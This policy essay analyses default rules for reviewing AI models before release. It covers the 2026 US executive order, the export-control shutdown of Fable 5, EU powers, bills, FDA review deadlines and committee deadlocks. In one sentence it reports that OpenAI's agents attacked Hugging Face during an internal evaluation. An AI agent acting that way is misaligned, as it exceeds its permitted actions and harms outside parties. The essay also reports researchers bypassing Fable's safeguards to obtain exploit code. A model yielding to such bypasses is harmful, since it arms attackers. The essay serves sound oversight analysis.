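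The default also matters less if the reviewer can pause or restart the review period. Kelsey could restart hers with a letter. EPA can formally extend a review by up to 90 days if it has good cause and publishes its reasons, but according to GAO it had done so only once since 2016. Instead, it relies on "voluntary suspensions", in which the company agrees to pause the 90-day review period. EPA obtained one in almost every case, so it doesn't consider itself to have missed the deadlines. Companies have little to gain from refusing, because they can't start production without a finding, and a rushed finding based on little information is likely to bring restrictions.

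A notify-and-wait rule can therefore protect the public nearly as well as an approval rule if the reviewers have time for every file, the maker has to prove safety, and a request for data stops the review clock. Kelsey had all three conditions in her favor. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff of its own and no published review clock, so the choice of default is likely to determine the outcome of many more releases.

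## Government review of AI models before release

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. US agencies can examine some models early if the developer agrees, and the European Commission can investigate a model once it is on the market. The US government has gone further than its own policy. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two new models worldwide, three days after launching them.

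### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark to test this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

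Some press accounts describe this as access in the 30 days before public release. Under the order's text, the 30-day period comes before the limited-access stage, so general release might follow weeks later.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer who gave the agencies three days would still be within the terms of the order. A notify-and-wait rule would make the developer wait for a fixed time. The agencies don't have to reach a conclusion by the end of the period, and the order gives them no power to object. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore contains neither an approval rule nor a veto rule, and it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model that the government's testers found alarming.

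The White House had considered a stricter version. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that a later draft made it voluntary but asked for up to 90 days, while companies pushed for 14. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The final order asked for 30 days. The shorter period gives testers less time to find problems, but it doesn't change the default outcome, because developers could have released their models anyway under the 90-day draft.

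A mandatory version would probably have failed in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to The Next Web. On 4 August, several technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) calls the current draft, so some details may still have been open. The White House decided not to publish the framework, although only the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer, such as which models it covers.

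The framework is hard to classify because it is secret. It could contain a time limit on reviews, or a procedure for officials to ask for changes, and the public wouldn't know. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds and time limits. She points out that export rules have long done this for other technologies with military uses. For instance, a company could look up whether its encryption was strong enough to need a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A threshold for AI is harder to publish because it depends on test results, and developers could train their models to the tests. De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or broad capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect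 a review.

### What "no changes" meant for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September shows that a favourable government review means little under this system. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that the government had reviewed the model before release and had not identified anything OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) says this is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI did not need the government's approval to release the model.

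Under the order, OpenAI could have launched even if officials had asked for changes. Brockman's statement is some evidence that the testers found nothing alarming, but it comes from the company, and the testers may have run out of time.

The lack of an approval also puts the developer at a disadvantage. A regulator that has formally approved a product normally needs a reason to reverse its decision. OpenAI had no such protection, and Anthropic had already learned in June that a model could go through government testing and still come off the market within days.

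### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

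At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government has confirmed the main facts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The letter was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler testified that they had not reviewed this letter and did not have to.

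A licence requirement is an approval rule, because a company may not export the item unless officials grant a licence. If they never answer, the item can't be exported. Unusually, the government applied this rule to Anthropic's models after they had been released. Until 12 June, nobody needed permission to offer them abroad. The government in effect vetoed the existing release and required approval for the models to return.

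That approval rule had no published standard. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, how long this would take and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

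The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick decided that the safeguards were good enough for a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026).

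He removed the need for a licence instead of granting one, so strictly he had not approved anything. But Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models, according to his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

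It is doubtful whether the hold prevented any harm. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If so, this was a wrong hold, and it cut off a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

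Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on. Kessler testified that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The hold led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

The legal basis is doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter covered almost all foreigners. It is also unclear whether anything was exported. A user who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

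The department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This is unconvincing, according to the essay, because the export rules do not count it as an export to show a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

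### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. A developer that skips the review still does not violate the order, but it now has reason to expect a letter.

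Critics on the right and the left say the review is no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating a licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the same view. Besides Fable, the main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June OpenAI delayed the model's full launch at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of government-vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

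"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because customers that officials had not accepted had to wait. The term fits other launches less well. Fable and Astra both went on sale without a licence. A developer that shares its model and hears nothing back will presumably launch it.

That is closer to a veto rule, except that the time for objecting never ends. Officials can object by private letter, before or after the launch, on grounds they haven't published. Developers get less certainty than under an ordinary veto rule, because the government's silence never counts as permission. The public also lacks the protection of an approval rule, because a model stays available until somebody in government notices a problem. With Fable, officials noticed only after a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners.

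Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned in June that government involvement in choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company was suing to overturn the label. The June letter may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but outsiders have no published standard to check it against.

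### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models only once they are on the market. It has had this power since 2 August 2026 and can use it when a developer's documentation is insufficient or when the Commission's panel of scientific experts raises an alert. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code.

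The Act does require early notice for the most capable models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before launching, but under Article 93 the Commission can later ask it to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

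The Commission's veto operates after release, so a model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing. Unlike the US letter, this power has published grounds and a published procedure, so a developer can prepare for it. Its weakness is that a recall would do little about a model whose weights were already public.

### Bills in Congress

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation can fix the problem permanently, because the next administration can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it. The White House Accord is not a substitute for legislation because it concerns the companies' internal oversight. Its signatories aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

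Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an AI model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes these terms as of mid-September, when the senators had not published a text.

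As described, the Senate draft is a veto rule. The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The veto's value depends on who runs them, because an agency that sees only the developer's own results will rarely find grounds to object. Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Anthropic's own draft is also a veto rule, but it would require a federal judge to order the halt. Under the Senate draft, the government blocks the model and the company has to sue. Under Anthropic's, the government has to sue, and the model stays available until the judge rules. If a case takes two months, the Senate draft could cost the company two months of sales of a safe model, while Anthropic's could expose the public to a dangerous model for two months. The second harm is much larger if the model could help someone build a weapon, so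 a bill like Anthropic's would need a way to get a temporary order within days.

The Ban Superintelligence Act uses permits, so it is an approval rule for the work it covers. Other bills leave the release decision with the developer. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a package of transparency duties, independent audits and security testing, and does not mention a power to stop a launch.

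| Regime or proposal | Who acts | What they must show | What happens meanwhile | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer, by volunteering | Nothing | The developer may release | Neither |
| Export-licence letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Department, then the company | The company must satisfy the department, by unpublished criteria | No foreign national may use the model | Approval, imposed after release |
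| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Grounds under the Act, such as a serious systemic risk | The model stays on the market | Veto after release |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | The government | That the model is unsafe | Release unless blocked; a blocked model's status during a lawsuit is unclear | Veto |
| Anthropic's draft | The government, through a federal judge | Grounds that persuade the judge | The model stays available | Veto |
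| Ban Superintelligence Act | The applicant for a permit | That it qualifies for the permit | The work waits | Approval |

Some of the strongest supporters of regulation want the government to have a veto. Anthropic wants it to be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a transparent process set by statute. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the June order insufficient and said the government needed the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Neither statement includes a requirement that every frontier model be licensed before release.

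### The case for and against approving models like drugs

Others have proposed "an FDA for AI", which would require a licence before release. The main argument for it comes from drug regulation, where companies have to produce evidence because they can't sell without it. Under the June order, a developer can decline to take part, and the government then learns nothing. An approval rule would prevent a developer that declined from selling its model.

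Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum set of experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

The product to be licensed is hard to define. The FDA approves a drug as a fixed substance, at a given dose for a given condition, but developers keep changing their AI models and customers connect them to new tools. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards and users. A licence for the underlying model would have covered both, while a licence for Fable alone might have lapsed when Anthropic added its new filter, unless the regulator had a quick way to approve small changes.

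Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial compares how often known outcomes occur in two groups of patients. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can say how large a trial would have to be to rule them out. They also argue that harm from a model can spread to people who never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it. Their last reason is that several companies may train, adapt, host and sell the same system, so it isn't obvious which of them should apply for the licence.

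They do not reject approval outright. They expect that governments will learn from other forms of AI regulation and that better tests will remove some of the obstacles. The June order may have helped with this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order ruled out an FDA for AI but set up the government benchmark such a regime would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. With a benchmark, a licence requirement could apply to only a few models.

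But a benchmark of cyber capabilities measures what a model can do, and the dispute over Fable was about whether its safeguards would hold. Testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards before the launch, yet within three days of it the government considered them inadequate. A regulator with an approval rule would have faced the same surprise, so it would also need the power to suspend models after release, on stated grounds. It would also have to decide how much weakness in safeguards to tolerate. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases.

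Approval before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there was no release to approve. A licence could also cover training and testing, but the regulator would then have to supervise work inside the laboratory, a much larger job than reviewing a finished product.

Opponents in the administration worry most about China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned the president that the May draft, which was voluntary, would slow American companies in the race with China. Anthropic's tests give this argument some support, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model, was one of those that matched Fable on the reported vulnerabilities. Holding back an American model does little good if a foreign model has the same abilities. The argument is much weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals, because holding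 it back could keep a new ability from attackers for months.

The US government also lacks the staff for licensing. According to Kessler, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses the risks of frontier models. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, which has since changed its name, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If models needed its approval, the centre would probably build up a queue like the one for new chemicals, unless Congress gave it more money or limited its reviews to a handful of models a year.

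## Time limits on review

A queue like EPA's makes people want a deadline. A *review clock* is the time limit for the reviewer's decision. Under a veto rule, the developer may release the model if the clock runs out before the committee vetoes it. Under an approval rule, the developer still needs approval after the clock runs out, but evidence from drug regulation suggests that a deadline can affect what reviewers decide.

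### The parts of a review clock

The time limit for a review can start when the developer submits the file or when the committee accepts the file as complete. If it starts at submission, the developer chooses the start date. A developer that submits on 20 December, for example, makes much of a 14-day limit fall over the holidays.

A request for data can pause the clock, so that the days already used still count, or reset it to zero. The rule must also specify who may extend the deadline. If the committee can extend it at will, the deadline does not limit the committee. If an extension needs the developer's consent, the committee depends on the people it is reviewing. Companies gave EPA that consent because they needed its finding, but a developer under a veto rule could refuse and launch as soon as the time ran out.

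The rule must also fix what happens when the clock expires:

- *Deemed approval* treats silence as a yes, so the model may go out. Any rule with this clause is a veto rule, whatever its title.
- *Deemed refusal* treats silence as a no. The model stays in, as it would under an approval rule without a deadline, but the developer now has a dated answer and can resubmit or appeal.
- *Referral upward* passes the file to a higher body, such as the full board. The rule then needs a default for the board as well, or the same silence can recur one level up.

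OpenAI's 30-minute limit on checking security alerts works like a deemed refusal because the default is a pause. Other time limits, such as the 30-day window in the June executive order, have no stated consequence when they expire.

### A 14-day clock

Suppose a developer submits a model to its safety committee on day 0 and plans to launch on day 15. The committee has 14 days to review it. On day 5, a member notices that the hacking tests used a version without internet access, although the version released to customers will have it. The committee asks for new tests, and the results arrive on day 12. When the committee meets on day 14, two of its five members haven't read them, so it adjourns without voting.

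The model stays unreleased under an approval rule, but under a veto rule the developer can launch on day 15 as planned. The developer has also gained from being slow, because the members would have had a week to read the results if they had arrived on day 7.

Under the veto rule, the launch date depends on how the request affects the clock. The table assumes the committee does nothing more after day 12.

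| Effect of the request on day 5 | Clock expires | Veto rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 14 | Launch from day 15 | Hold |
| Pauses the clock until the data arrive | Day 21 | Launch from day 22 | Hold |
| Resets the clock when the data arrive | Day 26 | Launch from day 27 | Hold |

A right to declare the file incomplete works like the rule in the bottom row. If the committee finds another gap on day 25, it can reset the clock again, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The veto rule is then close to an approval rule, as long as the committee keeps finding gaps and objecting to them before the deadline.

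A company that wants to keep the veto rule could narrow this right. For example, the committee might have three days to check the file against a published list of required tests. After that, a request could pause the clock but not reset it. In the example above, this check would have caught the problem only if the list required testers to give the model the same tools customers would get.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

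The best evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers comes from the FDA's approval rule for drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted time limits on its reviews. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, for standard ones. If it missed the limit for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

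Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 new drugs from 1950 to 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting in each month of a review. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. For standard drugs, the likelihood peaked in month 12 under the 12-month limit and in month 10 under the 10-month limit. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peaks. Since the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

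Researchers disagree about whether drugs approved close to the deadline were also less safe. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before the deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, counting safety withdrawals and new *black-box warnings* (the most serious warnings on US drug labels) in each group. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, they originally found severe problems with 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others, an *odds ratio* (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other) of about 5.

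The FDA could not reproduce these numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The researchers had counted only 88 of 314 drugs as approved near the deadline. The two sides may have used different deadlines, because a drug the FDA turns down gets a new deadline when the company resubmits it.

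Carpenter acknowledged that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. He released his data with a memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. This lowers the odds ratio to about 3.4.

The 2012 study then looked at 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease treated, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the year and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

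In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added other possible explanations to the analysis, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also taken part in the FDA's reply to the 2008 article, so both sides were already involved in the dispute.

One possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so those still waiting near the deadline may have been riskier from the start. If the link is real, this can't fully explain it, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals together, but only suggestive evidence that they make approvals less safe, and the size of any effect is uncertain.

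The harm could plausibly occur because the FDA usually settles a drug's label and consults outside advisers late in the review, when time is shortest. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff worried that they had too little time for both. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines.

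The FDA rushed to approve drugs even though they would have stayed off the market without its approval. This matters for a safety committee because an approval rule prevents release by default but doesn't prevent a rushed approval. The FDA could also have met its deadlines by rejecting drugs. The 2012 study covers only drugs that the agency eventually approved, so it can't show how many safe drugs the FDA rejected because of the deadline.

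Reviewers also rush when no formal deadline applies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports that about 20% of drug approvals are issued in a surge before the December holidays, more than twice what a month would have if approvals were spread evenly over the year. These drugs had more adverse outcomes than others. The researchers attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", regulators hurrying to meet internal targets before the year ends.

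### How long testers of AI models get

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week before its launch in May. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess the company's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources.

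Public records can't show whether this was typical. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 launch, but the length of their access is unknown. The list leaves out the many models whose outside tests were of undisclosed length. Even a stated period can mislead, because an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch may have less than seven days to work.

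*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model, and warns that this can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how much. A safety committee with a 14-day review limit could not use an outside test that takes a month unless the testers started well before the developer submitted its file.

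A short time limit could also expire before a developer finishes its own assessment. OpenAI needed 25 days to reach a firm conclusion after its first warning that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, so a 14-day limit starting with the warning would have expired before then. More time doesn't always help, though, since weeks of tests on Fable 5 missed the weakness that led to its shutdown.

OpenAI bases the timing of some pre-launch decisions on a result instead of a date. For Astra and similar models, it introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that staff must complete before using the model internally. This avoids the pressure of a fixed deadline, but it lets whoever runs the evaluation determine how long the delay lasts.

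### Models that change during the review

The model reviewers test may differ from the one the developer releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outside testers early *checkpoints* of GPT-5, which are versions saved during development. Early access gives testers more time, but their results may be out of date by launch.

A model can change a great deal within two weeks. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI began training an unreleased model on 28 August 2026. Four days later, OpenAI put it to work on a famous open problem in mathematics, using a swarm of about 10,000 agents. They finished on 5 September, while the model was still training and improving. If a 14-day review had begun on 1 September, the file would have described a model with four days of training,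 but the model would have had 18 days of training by the time the review ended.

A fixed time limit works only if the developer also freezes the model. The developer could submit one checkpoint as the release candidate, and the committee's decision, or its failure to respond in time, would apply only to that version. Developers will still want to make changes during the review, so the rule has to specify which changes restart the review period.

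The developer should at least repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities on each new checkpoint. The review clock could restart if any score moves by more than a margin set in advance. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 similarly required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further fine-tuning and similar improvements. Those thresholds are too large for a two-week review, but they show that a company can define a significant change before a launch depends on the definition.

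The time limit for review should start over when a model gets new tools, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A model that can only write text may describe an attack on a network, while the same model with internet access and a place to run code may be able to carry it out. Releasing a model to more users calls for a smaller review. When a developer moves from 50 vetted companies to the public, the earlier capability tests still apply, but the committee needs new evidence on whether the safeguards will withstand many more people trying to get past them.

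Time limits are difficult to set when the developer repairs the model during review. Suppose the committee asks for a stronger filter on day 10 and the developer adds it on day 12. If every change restarts the review period, the developer loses 12 days by doing what the committee wanted, and next time it may argue that the old filter was good enough. Adding a few days to test the repair would be fairer, provided the developer changes nothing else.

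Under a veto rule, restarting the review period postpones the earliest launch date, so the product team has a reason to call its changes minor. Someone outside that team should classify them. Under an approval rule, the developer needs the committee's approval whether or not the period restarts, so a restart mainly gives the committee more time to answer.

### Neglected, late and thin files

The main argument for a time limit is that it stops a committee from delaying a model's release through neglect. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

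The deadlines don't fully explain the faster reviews, because the fees introduced with them paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. An AI company that copied the deadlines without adding staff to its safety committee would make its reviewers rush.

A review deadline can prevent neglect even if missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval. The Rose Sheet's *EWG Seeks Realistic FDA Review Deadlines In Sunscreen Innovation Act* reports that the Environmental Working Group, an American advocacy group, took this position on a measure to speed up the FDA's review of sunscreen ingredients. The group supported realistic deadlines but opposed letting ingredients onto the market when the agency was late. A safety committee could likewise set deadlines and send late files to the full board while the model remains unreleased.

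Reviewers can still neglect applications if missing a deadline has no consequence. In 2008, the FDA relaxed its rules on meeting deadlines. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* reports that industry executives complained about a rise in missed deadlines, which left applications without an expected decision date. They asked the agency to announce a new date whenever it missed one. A safety committee could also announce a new date when it misses a deadline, and explain the delay to the board.

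The main argument against a time limit is that it can reward a developer for sending evidence late or leaving it out. This problem is most serious under deemed approval, where a model is approved automatically if the committee doesn't decide by the deadline. A rule could extend the deadline by a day for each day the developer takes to answer a request, and guarantee the committee at least a week to review any important new result. It could also treat a missing required test as a failed one.

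These measures don't deal with reviewers who rush because many files arrive together. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on research by Cohen and colleagues, outlines two remedies for drug reviews. One is to require regulators to spread approvals more evenly over time. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a busy period get another review before the final go-ahead.

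AI developers could adapt the holding tank more easily than drugmakers could, because they already release models in stages. A model that the committee cleared in a crowded week could go to a limited set of customers and get a second review before general release. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights would have to wait for the second review before giving anyone a copy.

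## Ties, absences and missing quorums

A committee with plenty of time can still fail to decide, because its members split evenly or too few of them can vote. Two US agencies have long experience of this. A tie lets a new electricity rate take effect at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), but blocks enforcement of campaign-finance law at the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### How a committee fails to decide

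A committee with an odd number of seats can still split evenly if a vacancy or recusal leaves an even number of voters. A member is *recused* when she takes no part because of a conflict of interest. For example, a director might be recused if she runs a company that has ordered early access to the model.

Absences can also leave a committee without a *quorum*, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. In September 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had three members and a quorum of three, according to Keith (2026), in *Wyden*, so it would have lost its quorum if one member had resigned. Members can also stay away on purpose to prevent a quorum, but this works only if too few people remain. TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner* reports that in November, Democratic senators boycotted a committee vote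 on a nominee to the FCC, and the Republicans approved her without them.

A rule also has to specify whether a majority means most of the seats or most of the people voting. At the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, two of five commissioners resigned before deciding a case, and a new commissioner declined to take part. The other three decided one of the charges by two votes to one. An appeals court refused to enforce the decision on that charge because it required three votes from a five-seat commission. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1967, so two votes were enough.

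### Who gains from a deadlock

A deadlock helps the members who prefer the default outcome, which is a hold under an approval rule and a release under a veto rule.

A member can also deny a committee its quorum by walking out. Suppose a committee of four has a quorum of three and one member is on leave. Any of the other three can end the meeting by leaving. A member who prefers the default outcome would gain by doing so, although under a veto rule this is true only if the time limit for a veto keeps running after the meeting ends.

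People who control the committee's membership can also cause a deadlock. The US Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, has four seats and needs three votes to act. In July 2026 President Trump dismissed two of its last three members and the third resigned, leaving it with none, according to USA Today's *Trump fires members of key election commission ahead of midterms* (2026). The commission had also been empty from December 2011 to January 2015. After that earlier vacancy, it adopted a policy that lets some operations continue without commissioners but reserves policymaking for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners*.

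A company's full board has a similar power if it appoints the safety committee. Under a veto rule, a board that wanted faster launches could leave seats empty until the committee could no longer object. Under an approval rule, empty seats would delay launches, so the same board would have a reason to fill them, though perhaps with people it expected to vote yes.

A tied vote can change the status quo if the law treats inaction as approval. The FCC deadlocked on a petition to excuse a telecoms company from certain regulations, and the law treated such a petition as granted if the FCC didn't act in time. Opponents argued that the tie left the regulations in place. The D.C. Circuit (2007) disagreed, holding that the commissioners' votes did not amount to action by the FCC.

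### The 2–2 split over electricity prices

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes sure wholesale electricity rates are "just and reasonable". A utility that wants to change its rates gives 60 days' notice, and the change takes effect unless FERC acts, so this is a veto rule. FERC has five seats and a quorum of three, and it acts by a majority of the members present. With one seat empty, it can split two against two, and the change then takes effect.

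That happened in 2014, over the results of a New England auction. Critics accused the owner of a coal-fired power station near Boston of manipulating the auction, according to Power Magazine's *Deadlock Strikes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Two commissioners wanted a hearing on whether the rates were lawful. The other two thought FERC couldn't question rates from an auction run under rules it had already approved. The rates took effect, and the consumer group Public Citizen and Connecticut officials went to court.

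In October 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it could not review the outcome of FERC's deadlock over a rate filing. FERC can act only by majority vote, so the deadlock had produced no order to review. The court also could not treat FERC's failure to act as a breach of duty, because the law did not require FERC to act on a rate filing. The judges said Congress would have to remedy any unfairness.

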